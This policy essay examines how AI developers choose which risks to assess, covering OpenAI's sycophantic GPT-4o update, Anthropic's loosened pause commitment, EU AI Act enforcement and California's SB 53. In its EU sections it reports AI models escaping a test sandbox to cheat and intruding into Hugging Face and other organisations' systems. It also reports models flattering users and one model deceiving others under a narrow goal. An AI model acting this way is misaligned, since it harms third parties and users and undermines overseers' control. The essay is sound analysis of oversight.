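*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 release reports from developers with 183 evaluations done after release, and also drew on interviews with developers. Companies' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined for bias and environmental impact. Academics and nonprofits covered bias and harmful content better, but they could not replace companies as a source on training data, the labour behind content moderation, or computing infrastructure. In the interviews, developers indicated that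 such disclosures were often a low priority unless they helped sell the product or a law required them. These interviews are more direct evidence of commercial motives than an omission from a framework's list, because they come from people who set the priorities.

### Persuasion and flattery

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included persuasion as a risk category. Under that framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o, then its main model, borderline "medium" for persuasion. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its models for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

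OpenAI didn't show which of its five tests persuasion had failed, though the tests could support the change, since persuasion usually works gradually and societies can sometimes undo its effects. The tests also require that a risk be measurable, so a company that never develops a good measure of a risk can exclude it for that reason.

Five months later DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could use to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, so it is hard to argue that manipulation can't belong in a safety framework. The addition also counts against the idea that companies simply leave out whatever threatens their business, because DeepMind belongs to Google, which has at least as much to lose from a debate about manipulative technology. YouTube, which Google also owns, was the platform that named addiction in its EU risk report. OpenAI's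 record is mixed too, since it kept cybersecurity in its framework and that category later delayed one of its most important models.

DeepMind's threshold covers the deliberate misuse of a model, but not a chatbot that wins users' trust by flattering them. OpenAI had this problem when it updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, ten days after revising its framework. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

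In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward agreement, and the company thought the new signal had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Its pre-release tests included none specifically for sycophancy, and its ongoing research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

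The most likely explanation for this is that commercial success influenced what OpenAI measured. The company counted users' approval as evidence that the model was good, when in this case it was also a sign of the harm. Ignorance explains only part of what happened, since OpenAI was already studying the problem and had heard a warning from its testers. The episode doesn't look like concealment either, because the company reversed the update quickly, published an unflattering account and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a release.

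In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety testing. It estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition and data, but it shows that a developer can measure this risk when it decides to.

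### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer can make its safety framework less demanding by leaving out a danger, or by listing the danger but requiring less of itself in response. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy that dropped the unconditional promise.

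Anthropic now promises to delay a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. If rivals are close behind and their safeguards are poor or unknown, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

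The company argues that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the market to careless ones. Suppose two companies have equal sales, and the careful one creates one unit of risk while the careless one creates three. If the careful company stops and all its customers move to its rival, the total risk rises from four units to six. If none of them move, it falls to three. Stopping lowers the total risk only if fewer than a third of the customers move. The argument therefore depends on an estimate of what rivals and customers would do, and the company making that estimate benefits from a pessimistic one.

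Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, notes that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar promises. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that the old text had been clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that making an unconditional policy conditional was a massive change. Both can be right, since a developer that can rewrite its own promises is held to even a firm one only while rewriting it would be embarrassing.

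Unlike xAI, Anthropic explained its change at length. It also promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk, even if other companies' models are as dangerous. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the existence of those other models, the board and the Trust must approve the decision. These commitments make the company's reasoning easier to examine, but they don't replace the promise to stop.

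Earlier revisions had also reduced Anthropic's obligations. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it completed some tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't rush. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 protections, it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that criminals seeking weapons were more likely to trick a public model than to steal one. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic itself judged whether they justified reducing its obligations.

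### Warnings that invite regulation

Developers' frequent public warnings about disaster suggest that they are not trying to keep regulators calm. In June 2026 Anthropic asked governments to make developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage outside evaluators and disclose the results (Anthropic, 2026). In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Pacifici, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*). In September the leaders of frontier developers backed slowing AI development.

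Such warnings can also serve a company. A company that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers and investors that the model is very capable. Rules that require expensive tests burden small competitors more than large ones. A slowdown that binds everyone hurts each company less than stopping alone would, and it may preserve the leaders' position. None of this shows that the warnings are insincere or false. But a developer's public warnings about powerful AI are poor evidence that it would disclose a risk that only made its product less attractive.

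Reports of failures are better evidence, because they do little to advertise a model. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes tests in which two Claude models that could operate a computer knowingly gave small amounts of help towards making chemical weapons. When told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly, one of them also seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others.

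Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, disclosed that the company had failed for eleven months to run its biological weapons classifiers on conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's framework relies more heavily on these classifiers than on any other safeguard against biological weapons, one of the main dangers it covers. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

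The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had revealed alarming things it didn't have to disclose. He thought better of the company for this, provided it wasn't leaving out the worst, which outsiders can't check from Anthropic's report. He also disputed several of the company's arguments. METR had similarly found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

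The disclosures are strong evidence that at least one developer will report serious failures within the categories it has chosen, but they reveal much less about the choice of categories. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three in the August report: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A company can be candid about all three and still publish no comparable assessment of emotional dependence.

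### Which omissions fit the companies' interests

Emotional dependence is the best example of a risk that developers may have a commercial reason to leave out, because a remedy might make people use a chatbot less. OpenAI was already studying emotional dependence when it released a flattering model without a test for it. The frameworks' focus on catastrophes justifies omitting the risk from those documents, but it doesn't explain why a company would also omit it from its ordinary release tests. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to those tests.

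Persuasion is weaker evidence that commercial interests shape what the frameworks cover. OpenAI removed a persuasion category that could have blocked a product and gave little explanation, but DeepMind had similar interests and added one. A disagreement about which harms are severe enough to include would explain the difference equally well.

Anthropic chose not to set a threshold for cyberattacks in its policy. Mowshowitz finds the exclusion odd, but it doesn't look like an attempt to hide the danger, since the company often warns about such attacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of its models for hacking, as well as influence operations, surveillance and fraud. As a result of the exclusion, Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, which forces a decision about a model once it becomes good enough at hacking.

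The frameworks also handle companies' internal use of their models poorly, although covering it could slow the companies' own research. Anthropic includes its riskiest internal models in its reports and names its own chief executive among the people who might misuse a powerful model. But it lists the controls that would prevent this misuse among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to adopt unilaterally.

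Job loss and the concentration of power are harder to classify. Developers have a motive for leaving both out of their frameworks, because they profit from selling systems that can do people's work, and an obvious remedy for concentrated power is to limit the most successful developers. But they don't hide the subject of jobs, on which Anthropic publishes research, and there is also an innocent explanation for both omissions. A classifier can block a question about nerve gas, but no safeguard inside a model can decide how a country shares the gains from automation. Saeri and colleagues assign such problems to competition policy and labour protections rather than to developers' safety teams. A government that wants a risk model for unemployment will have to build one or commission it from someone other than the developers, and it will need the developers' data on how people use their models.

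## The EU AI Office and the 2026 incidents of AI agents entering outside systems

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess certain risks, whether or not they would have chosen them. A Code of Practice lists four, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. In late July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models that use software to carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their tests and entered other organisations' computer systems. Loss of control was already on the EU's list, so the incidents show how much a regulator still depends on developers even when they did not write the list of risks.

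### What a developer must do

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the AI Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The term has a broader meaning in the Digital Services Act. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to a summary of Article 55 by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

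The law is vague about how to do this, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, and Meta refused. The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

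Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Manipulation is the main addition for most of the developers compared earlier, because only Google DeepMind already had a threshold for it.

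A developer must also search for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society. The examples it must consider include public mental health, economic security and the concentration of power. These are close to the subjects that developers' own frameworks mostly omit. But the developer has to do further work on such a risk only if it concludes that the risk is systemic. It could argue that emotional dependence doesn't qualify because people also become attached to much weaker chatbots. That may be a correct reading of the law, and it would spare the developer the further work.

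| Question | Who answers it under the Code | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | The Code fixes four, and the developer identifies any others | Tell developers about further risks, which they must take into account |
| By what method? | The developer writes the scenarios, chooses the tests and estimates likelihood and severity | Question the method or evaluate the model itself |
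| Who holds the data? | The developer | Demand documents and access to the model |
| Is the risk acceptable? | The developer, using criteria that it wrote | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

The developer has a lot of freedom in how it develops scenarios and estimates risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the full *Safety & Security Chapter*, the number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate", and a risk estimate may be a single word such as "moderate". Researchers could compare German banks' default estimates because each was a percentage, but they can't compare one company's "moderate" with another's "low" in the same way.

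For each of the four named risks, the developer must define measurable capability levels, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must then explain why the risk at each level is acceptable and leave a safety margin. CSET thinks that setting these levels in advance stops a company from adjusting its risk tolerance just before a release. This is true as long as the levels stay fixed, but a developer may revise its framework if it records what changed and why. Anthropic's and xAI's revisions show how much a company can change this way.

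The developer puts the results in a model report, which the AI Office must normally receive by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also contain all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. For its most capable models, the developer generally updates the report at least every six months. The Office gets the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, but the public may see only a summary or nothing at all.

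This is much more than the public learns from a safety framework, but it is still the developer's own account, and a company can base it largely on work it was already doing. OpenAI, for example, explains its compliance with the Code in a document that builds on its Preparedness Framework.

### When outsiders must test the model

The Code requires the developer to have independent outside evaluators, as well as its own staff, test a model for systemic risks. The evaluators must not depend on the developer for money or management. The developer must give them enough time, computing power and access, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. The developer chooses the evaluators but must explain its choice to the AI Office.

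One of the two exceptions lets a developer skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different route to harm. The exception makes sense for a minor variant of an old model and should rarely apply to a new flagship, which is marketed on its higher scores. But the developer runs the benchmarks and decides whether a new route to harm is foreseeable.

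The other exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to find any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of sufficient effort. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and justify the missing evaluation in its model report. This exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release through no fault of the developer, but it makes the rule weakest when many companies want evaluators at once, which is also when outside testing would be most useful.

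After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless the exception for similar models applies. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 working days. Outsiders can therefore look for problems that the developer's own scenarios missed, but only once the model is on the market.

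### What the AI Office can do, and with how many people

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the law gave the Commission no power to enforce them for the first year. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* shows the effect in May 2026, when OpenAI had offered access to a model but a Commission spokesperson could not yet say whether Anthropic would do the same.

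*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Yicai, lists the Commission's powers that took effect on 2 August. The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model and require access to it under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93, and impose fines under Article 101. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the fines at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be €600 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes further rules on how developers must provide access and how the Commission picks independent experts to help. Those rules have been in force since 10 August.

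The Commission also has a scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that, in July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year it would lack full powers. But it announced the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), ten months into that year.

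Alerts, and the complaint and whistleblower channels that the Office opened in August, matter because they bypass a developer's management. The FAA might have learned about the slow test pilot years earlier if one of the Boeing employees who knew had used such a channel.

The unit that uses the new powers has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the safety unit. They also warned that the staff had so many urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow frontier AI development.

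If ten developers each release a major model every six months, and the Office tests each model for the four named risks, it would run 80 evaluations a year. If each evaluation takes three people 20 working days, the total is 4,800 working days, so 36 people could do all the testing in about 60% of their working time. They would have to handle every model report, incident and legal dispute in the rest. The European Central Bank needed about five years to review banks' internal models, and those models did not change every few months.

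### The incidents of 2026

In the week of 20 July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure environment during an internal cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to cheat on the test, according to Stan. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship product, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. They spent roughly four days inside Hugging Face's systems, as *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) reports that the models also breached four other platforms.

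By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that, according to Google, the model had believed it was acting within the scope of the test. If so, this failure, unlike OpenAI's, was closer to a misunderstanding than to cheating, though that difference may not have reassured the affected companies much.

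| Incident | How it became public | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in Hugging Face's systems, July | OpenAI disclosed it, and Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself | An incident report |
| Anthropic model in three organisations' systems | Anthropic disclosed it by the end of July | Notice before publication |
| OpenAI agents and the software registry RubyGems, May | Independent researchers revealed it on 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |
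| Google model in three companies' systems | Google disclosed it on 18 September | Unclear |

In the RubyGems case, the researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. In another case, OpenAI's agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that the company did not report this case, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it did.

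### How the Commission found out

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from "a company blog post". But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

The official didn't say how long before. The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved, and the Commission's statement doesn't make clear whether OpenAI met that deadline. Benifei therefore seems to have been wrong about the order of events, but his larger complaint still holds. The Commission heard about the incident from the company that had caused it, even if through a private message rather than a blog post. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small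 technology firms, similarly wrote that almost everything known about the breach came from OpenAI.

OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face intrusion is also weak evidence that it would report an incident nobody else had noticed. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, so OpenAI probably could not have kept it secret. The RubyGems case is more informative because the public learned of it from outsiders, about four months after it happened in May. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly, and the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. OpenAI may also have sincerely thought the incident was trivial, or may not have known about it in May.

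The reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly will have fewer incidents to report. The rule could therefore discourage close monitoring, much as the firm in the first section would rather not study its own plant. The Code tells developers to look for incidents, including in media reports and research papers, but the AI Office would have to examine a company's monitoring to know whether the company reported few incidents because its models are safe or because it wasn't watching them carefully.

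OpenAI has since changed its practice. In mid-September it published further cases of models acting in unexpected ways and announced an internal process for reporting such cases faster. It did so shortly after the Commission warned the industry to take incident reporting seriously, and within days of the researchers' revelations.

### What the developers had assessed beforehand

The developers' published frameworks treated hacking ability and loss of control separately, and OpenAI and Anthropic each had a threshold for only one of them. In the Hugging Face case, a model used its hacking ability against a third party without being instructed to, while the developer was measuring that ability. None of the published frameworks has a separate threshold for this combination.

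This looks somewhat like the gap in Boeing's failure analysis of MCAS, but OpenAI had put the models in a closed test environment, presumably because it knew they might do damage outside one. The Code also expects developers to isolate their models. So OpenAI had recognised the danger but overestimated the safeguard, which is closer to understating a risk than to omitting it. I find little here to suggest that a commercial motive kept the scenario out of the frameworks, since the embarrassment of a breakout far outweighs the cost of better isolation.

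In August, after its incident, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. The incident doesn't prove that the earlier estimate was wrong, because that estimate concerned catastrophic harm and the intrusions fell far short of that.

The AI Office can make this comparison better than the public can. It should have a model report for GPT-5.6 Sol that includes OpenAI's loss-of-control scenarios and the conditions under which its safety case would no longer hold. If the report contains a scenario like the Hugging Face breach, the Office can ask why OpenAI thought the isolation would work. If it doesn't, the Office has found a gap in the risk model. But a model report is due when a model goes on the market, so the Office may have had nothing comparable for the unreleased model.

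### The information requests

The Commission used its new powers for the first time in the week of 24 August, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, gives the date as 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Most of these seem to have concerned copyright and training data, and only some developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety.

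Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. As she described them, these questions cover safeguards and checks, but not how a developer chose its scenarios or why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. The Code leaves developers the most freedom on those two points.

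In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the July incidents. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies in her remarks in Dublin on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as listing "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These match the August topics, so Euronews may have been describing the same requests rather than a new round.

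The accounts of the investigation don't explain what was missing from the voluntary documents. One general reason to make a formal request is that the regulator chooses the questions, whereas a company decides what to put in a voluntary document. A company that ignores a formal request can also face a fine after a further demand.

On 9 October, the Commission called the scientific panel to a special meeting on loss of control, where Virkkunen said that the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, and its questions suggest what it still lacked. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked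 about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission had to ask how many incidents there had been, so it presumably did not have a count it trusted, almost four months after the first disclosure. Bank supervisors had reliable counts of defaults and trading losses because banks had to record them in a standard form. The Commission's question about revised risk assessments is an improvement on August because it covers the developers' reasoning as well as their safeguards.

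### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

The Commission's powers may not fully cover models that are not yet on the market, the kind that caused the most trouble. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) explains that nobody is sure how this applies when a model leaves a closed test and attacks a real system. This happened to Hugging Face during what OpenAI intended as a laboratory test.

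Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the exemption probably puts the incident outside the Act's reporting rules. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus. He points out that the Act regulates products, so many of its terms assume that a company has already put something on the market. The Commission takes the broader view that the duties cover a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code supports this view, since its signatories accept that they should manage risks during development too. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, and a court might side with Küsters.

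*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) takes a middle position, concluding that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The case for coverage is helped by the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe. If only the unreleased model had escaped, the damage might have been the same but the legal case for coverage much weaker.

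OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was mainly responsible. It may well be right, but it also holds most of the evidence about what each model did. A regulator that accepts OpenAI's account could therefore also be accepting its view of whether the law applies. Access to the original records would let the AI Office check that account, but if the narrow reading of the law is correct, OpenAI could dispute whether it has to provide them.

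The same doubt applies to the remedies. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but those powers don't cover one that exists only inside a developer's data centre. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also claim to have fixed the problem, or to have shut the model down and moved to another. He wants regulators to specify which safeguards they may demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has solved the problem. Cutting access would be useful during testing, provided the law lets the Office order it at that stage.

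### Are the Act's powers enough?

In November, the AI policy and safety organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the EU's leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' "self-declarations". They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests. They also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

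In September, the Commission had answered calls for new safeguards by saying that the EU already had "everything in place". Benifei agrees that the legal powers exist, but says the AI Office needs political backing, money and technical expertise to use them.

These positions are closer than they sound. Most of the letter's requests would use powers the Commission already has, and Benifei's list of what the Office lacks largely matches those requests. The real disagreement is over whether the Act applies to models in testing, which better staffing can't settle. If the Commission's reading prevails, the Office could inspect a model and its containment before a dangerous test begins. If it doesn't, the EU would have to amend the Act or keep relying on what developers volunteer about their unreleased models.

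"Self-declarations" fairly describes how the system has worked so far, since the steps against OpenAI and Anthropic that the Commission had made public by late November were requests for information. The term describes the law less well, because the Office is allowed to test models itself. Verification would also have limits. Repeating OpenAI's tests could show whether it reported the scores correctly, but the Hugging Face incident was a failure of the test conditions. To catch such a failure, the Office would also have to ask what could go wrong during the test.

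## California's law: developers assess and the state verifies

California has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), follows the principle of "trust but verify". The developer designs and carries out the risk assessment and discloses the results, and the government has some way to check them. The reasoning behind this approach is the most developed case for making developers the main source of a regulator's risk models. But less than nine months after the law took effect in January 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of it, and in November his administration recommended that the state set the standards itself.

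### Why California trusted developers

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, undergo a yearly outside audit and be able to shut the models down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Newsom objected that the bill imposed strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting. He then asked three leaders of research institutions, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for advice. Their group published its conclusions in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

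A government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless rules, and one that waits for better evidence may act too late, so Bommasani and colleagues propose starting with rules that produce evidence. Developers know the most about their models' abilities and risks, and they have already collected much of this information for their own decisions, so sharing it takes little extra work. They can publish what their competitors already know and share more sensitive material with the government in confidence. In 2024 they disclosed little of it. In an index of openness, fourteen major developers averaged 31% for openness about their measures to reduce risk and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use.

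Developers' disclosures had already changed the group's view of the risks. Between its March 2025 draft and the final version in June, the group found growing evidence that models could help novices make weapons. Some of this evidence came from developers, and outsiders would have struggled to establish it themselves. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help with known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

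Bommasani and colleagues also expect disclosure to improve companies' behaviour. If everyone can see and trust each company's account of its safety practices, careless companies will stand out and careful ones will have a better defence in court. But this works only if somebody checks the accounts, because a careless company can write one that is as reassuring as a careful company's.

The group therefore didn't want governments to accept developers' claims without checking them. It thought developers alone could not fully understand the technology, and it called for outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

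### Lessons from tobacco and other industries

Outside studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in 1954 they paid for public statements stressing that it was uncertain. When the US government first required a warning on cigarette packets in 1966, the companies successfully lobbied for a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Lawsuits eventually exposed what the companies had known. A 1998 settlement required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

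Energy companies behaved similarly. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980, six months after an engineer told the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt", the institute published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels.

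Internal documents from both industries show that companies knew of the risk. Bommasani and colleagues don't suggest that AI companies have the same motives. They conclude that governments should use the industry's expertise but have independent people verify its claims, because companies can distort public understanding even when good evidence is available.

Scientists could study smoking through death records and the climate through temperature readings, neither of which the companies controlled. But before a frontier model's release, outsiders have no such data unless the developer gives them access. Verification is therefore more necessary for AI than it was for tobacco, and harder.

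The report's third case is the internet, whose designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's experimental program got out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. Researchers had long known about the weaknesses, but policymakers kept responding to individual incidents and the insecure design stayed in place. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a reason to act on AI before the harm is fully documented.

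They also give three examples of successful regulation, which fit their conclusion less well. Building codes fix details as small as the height of a stair. The US government made seat belts compulsory in new cars in 1968, against the industry's opposition. Government agencies evaluate the safety of pesticides and can reassess it later. In each case the government set the standard, so the examples support stricter regulation than letting companies set standards and then checking their work. The group would probably answer that the science of testing AI models was too immature for a government to know what to prescribe.

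### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

Lawmakers defined the risk that these companies must assess. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

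- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its management of risks from internal use. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A revision like xAI's in 2025 would now need a published justification, but the law gives no official the power to reject that justification.

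When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. If it used no outside evaluators, it can comply by saying so. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it keeps the full version for five years and, where possible, describes what it removed.

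The law also clearly covers models that the public cannot use, whereas the application of the EU's AI Act to unreleased models is in dispute. Every three months, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The developer may set another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing. The office receives only summaries, which it must keep confidential, so outside experts cannot point out what is missing from them.

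### What the definition leaves out

The definition omits some large harms. Suppose criminals use a model to break into a power company and cause $2 billion in damage. If a person supervises the model throughout, the attack falls outside the definition, because expert-level help counts only when it concerns weapons of mass destruction. The infrastructure attack that Touzet and colleagues use to illustrate an event tree could easily fall outside it for the same reason.

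The words "single incident" create another gap. If a model acting without supervision defrauded 200,000 people of $10,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 200,000 separate incidents. The definition also omits harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice covers, as well as emotional dependence, unemployment and the concentration of power. It exempts lawful activity by the federal government, including military use, however dangerous. Unlike the Code, California's law does not require developers to search for further kinds of risk.

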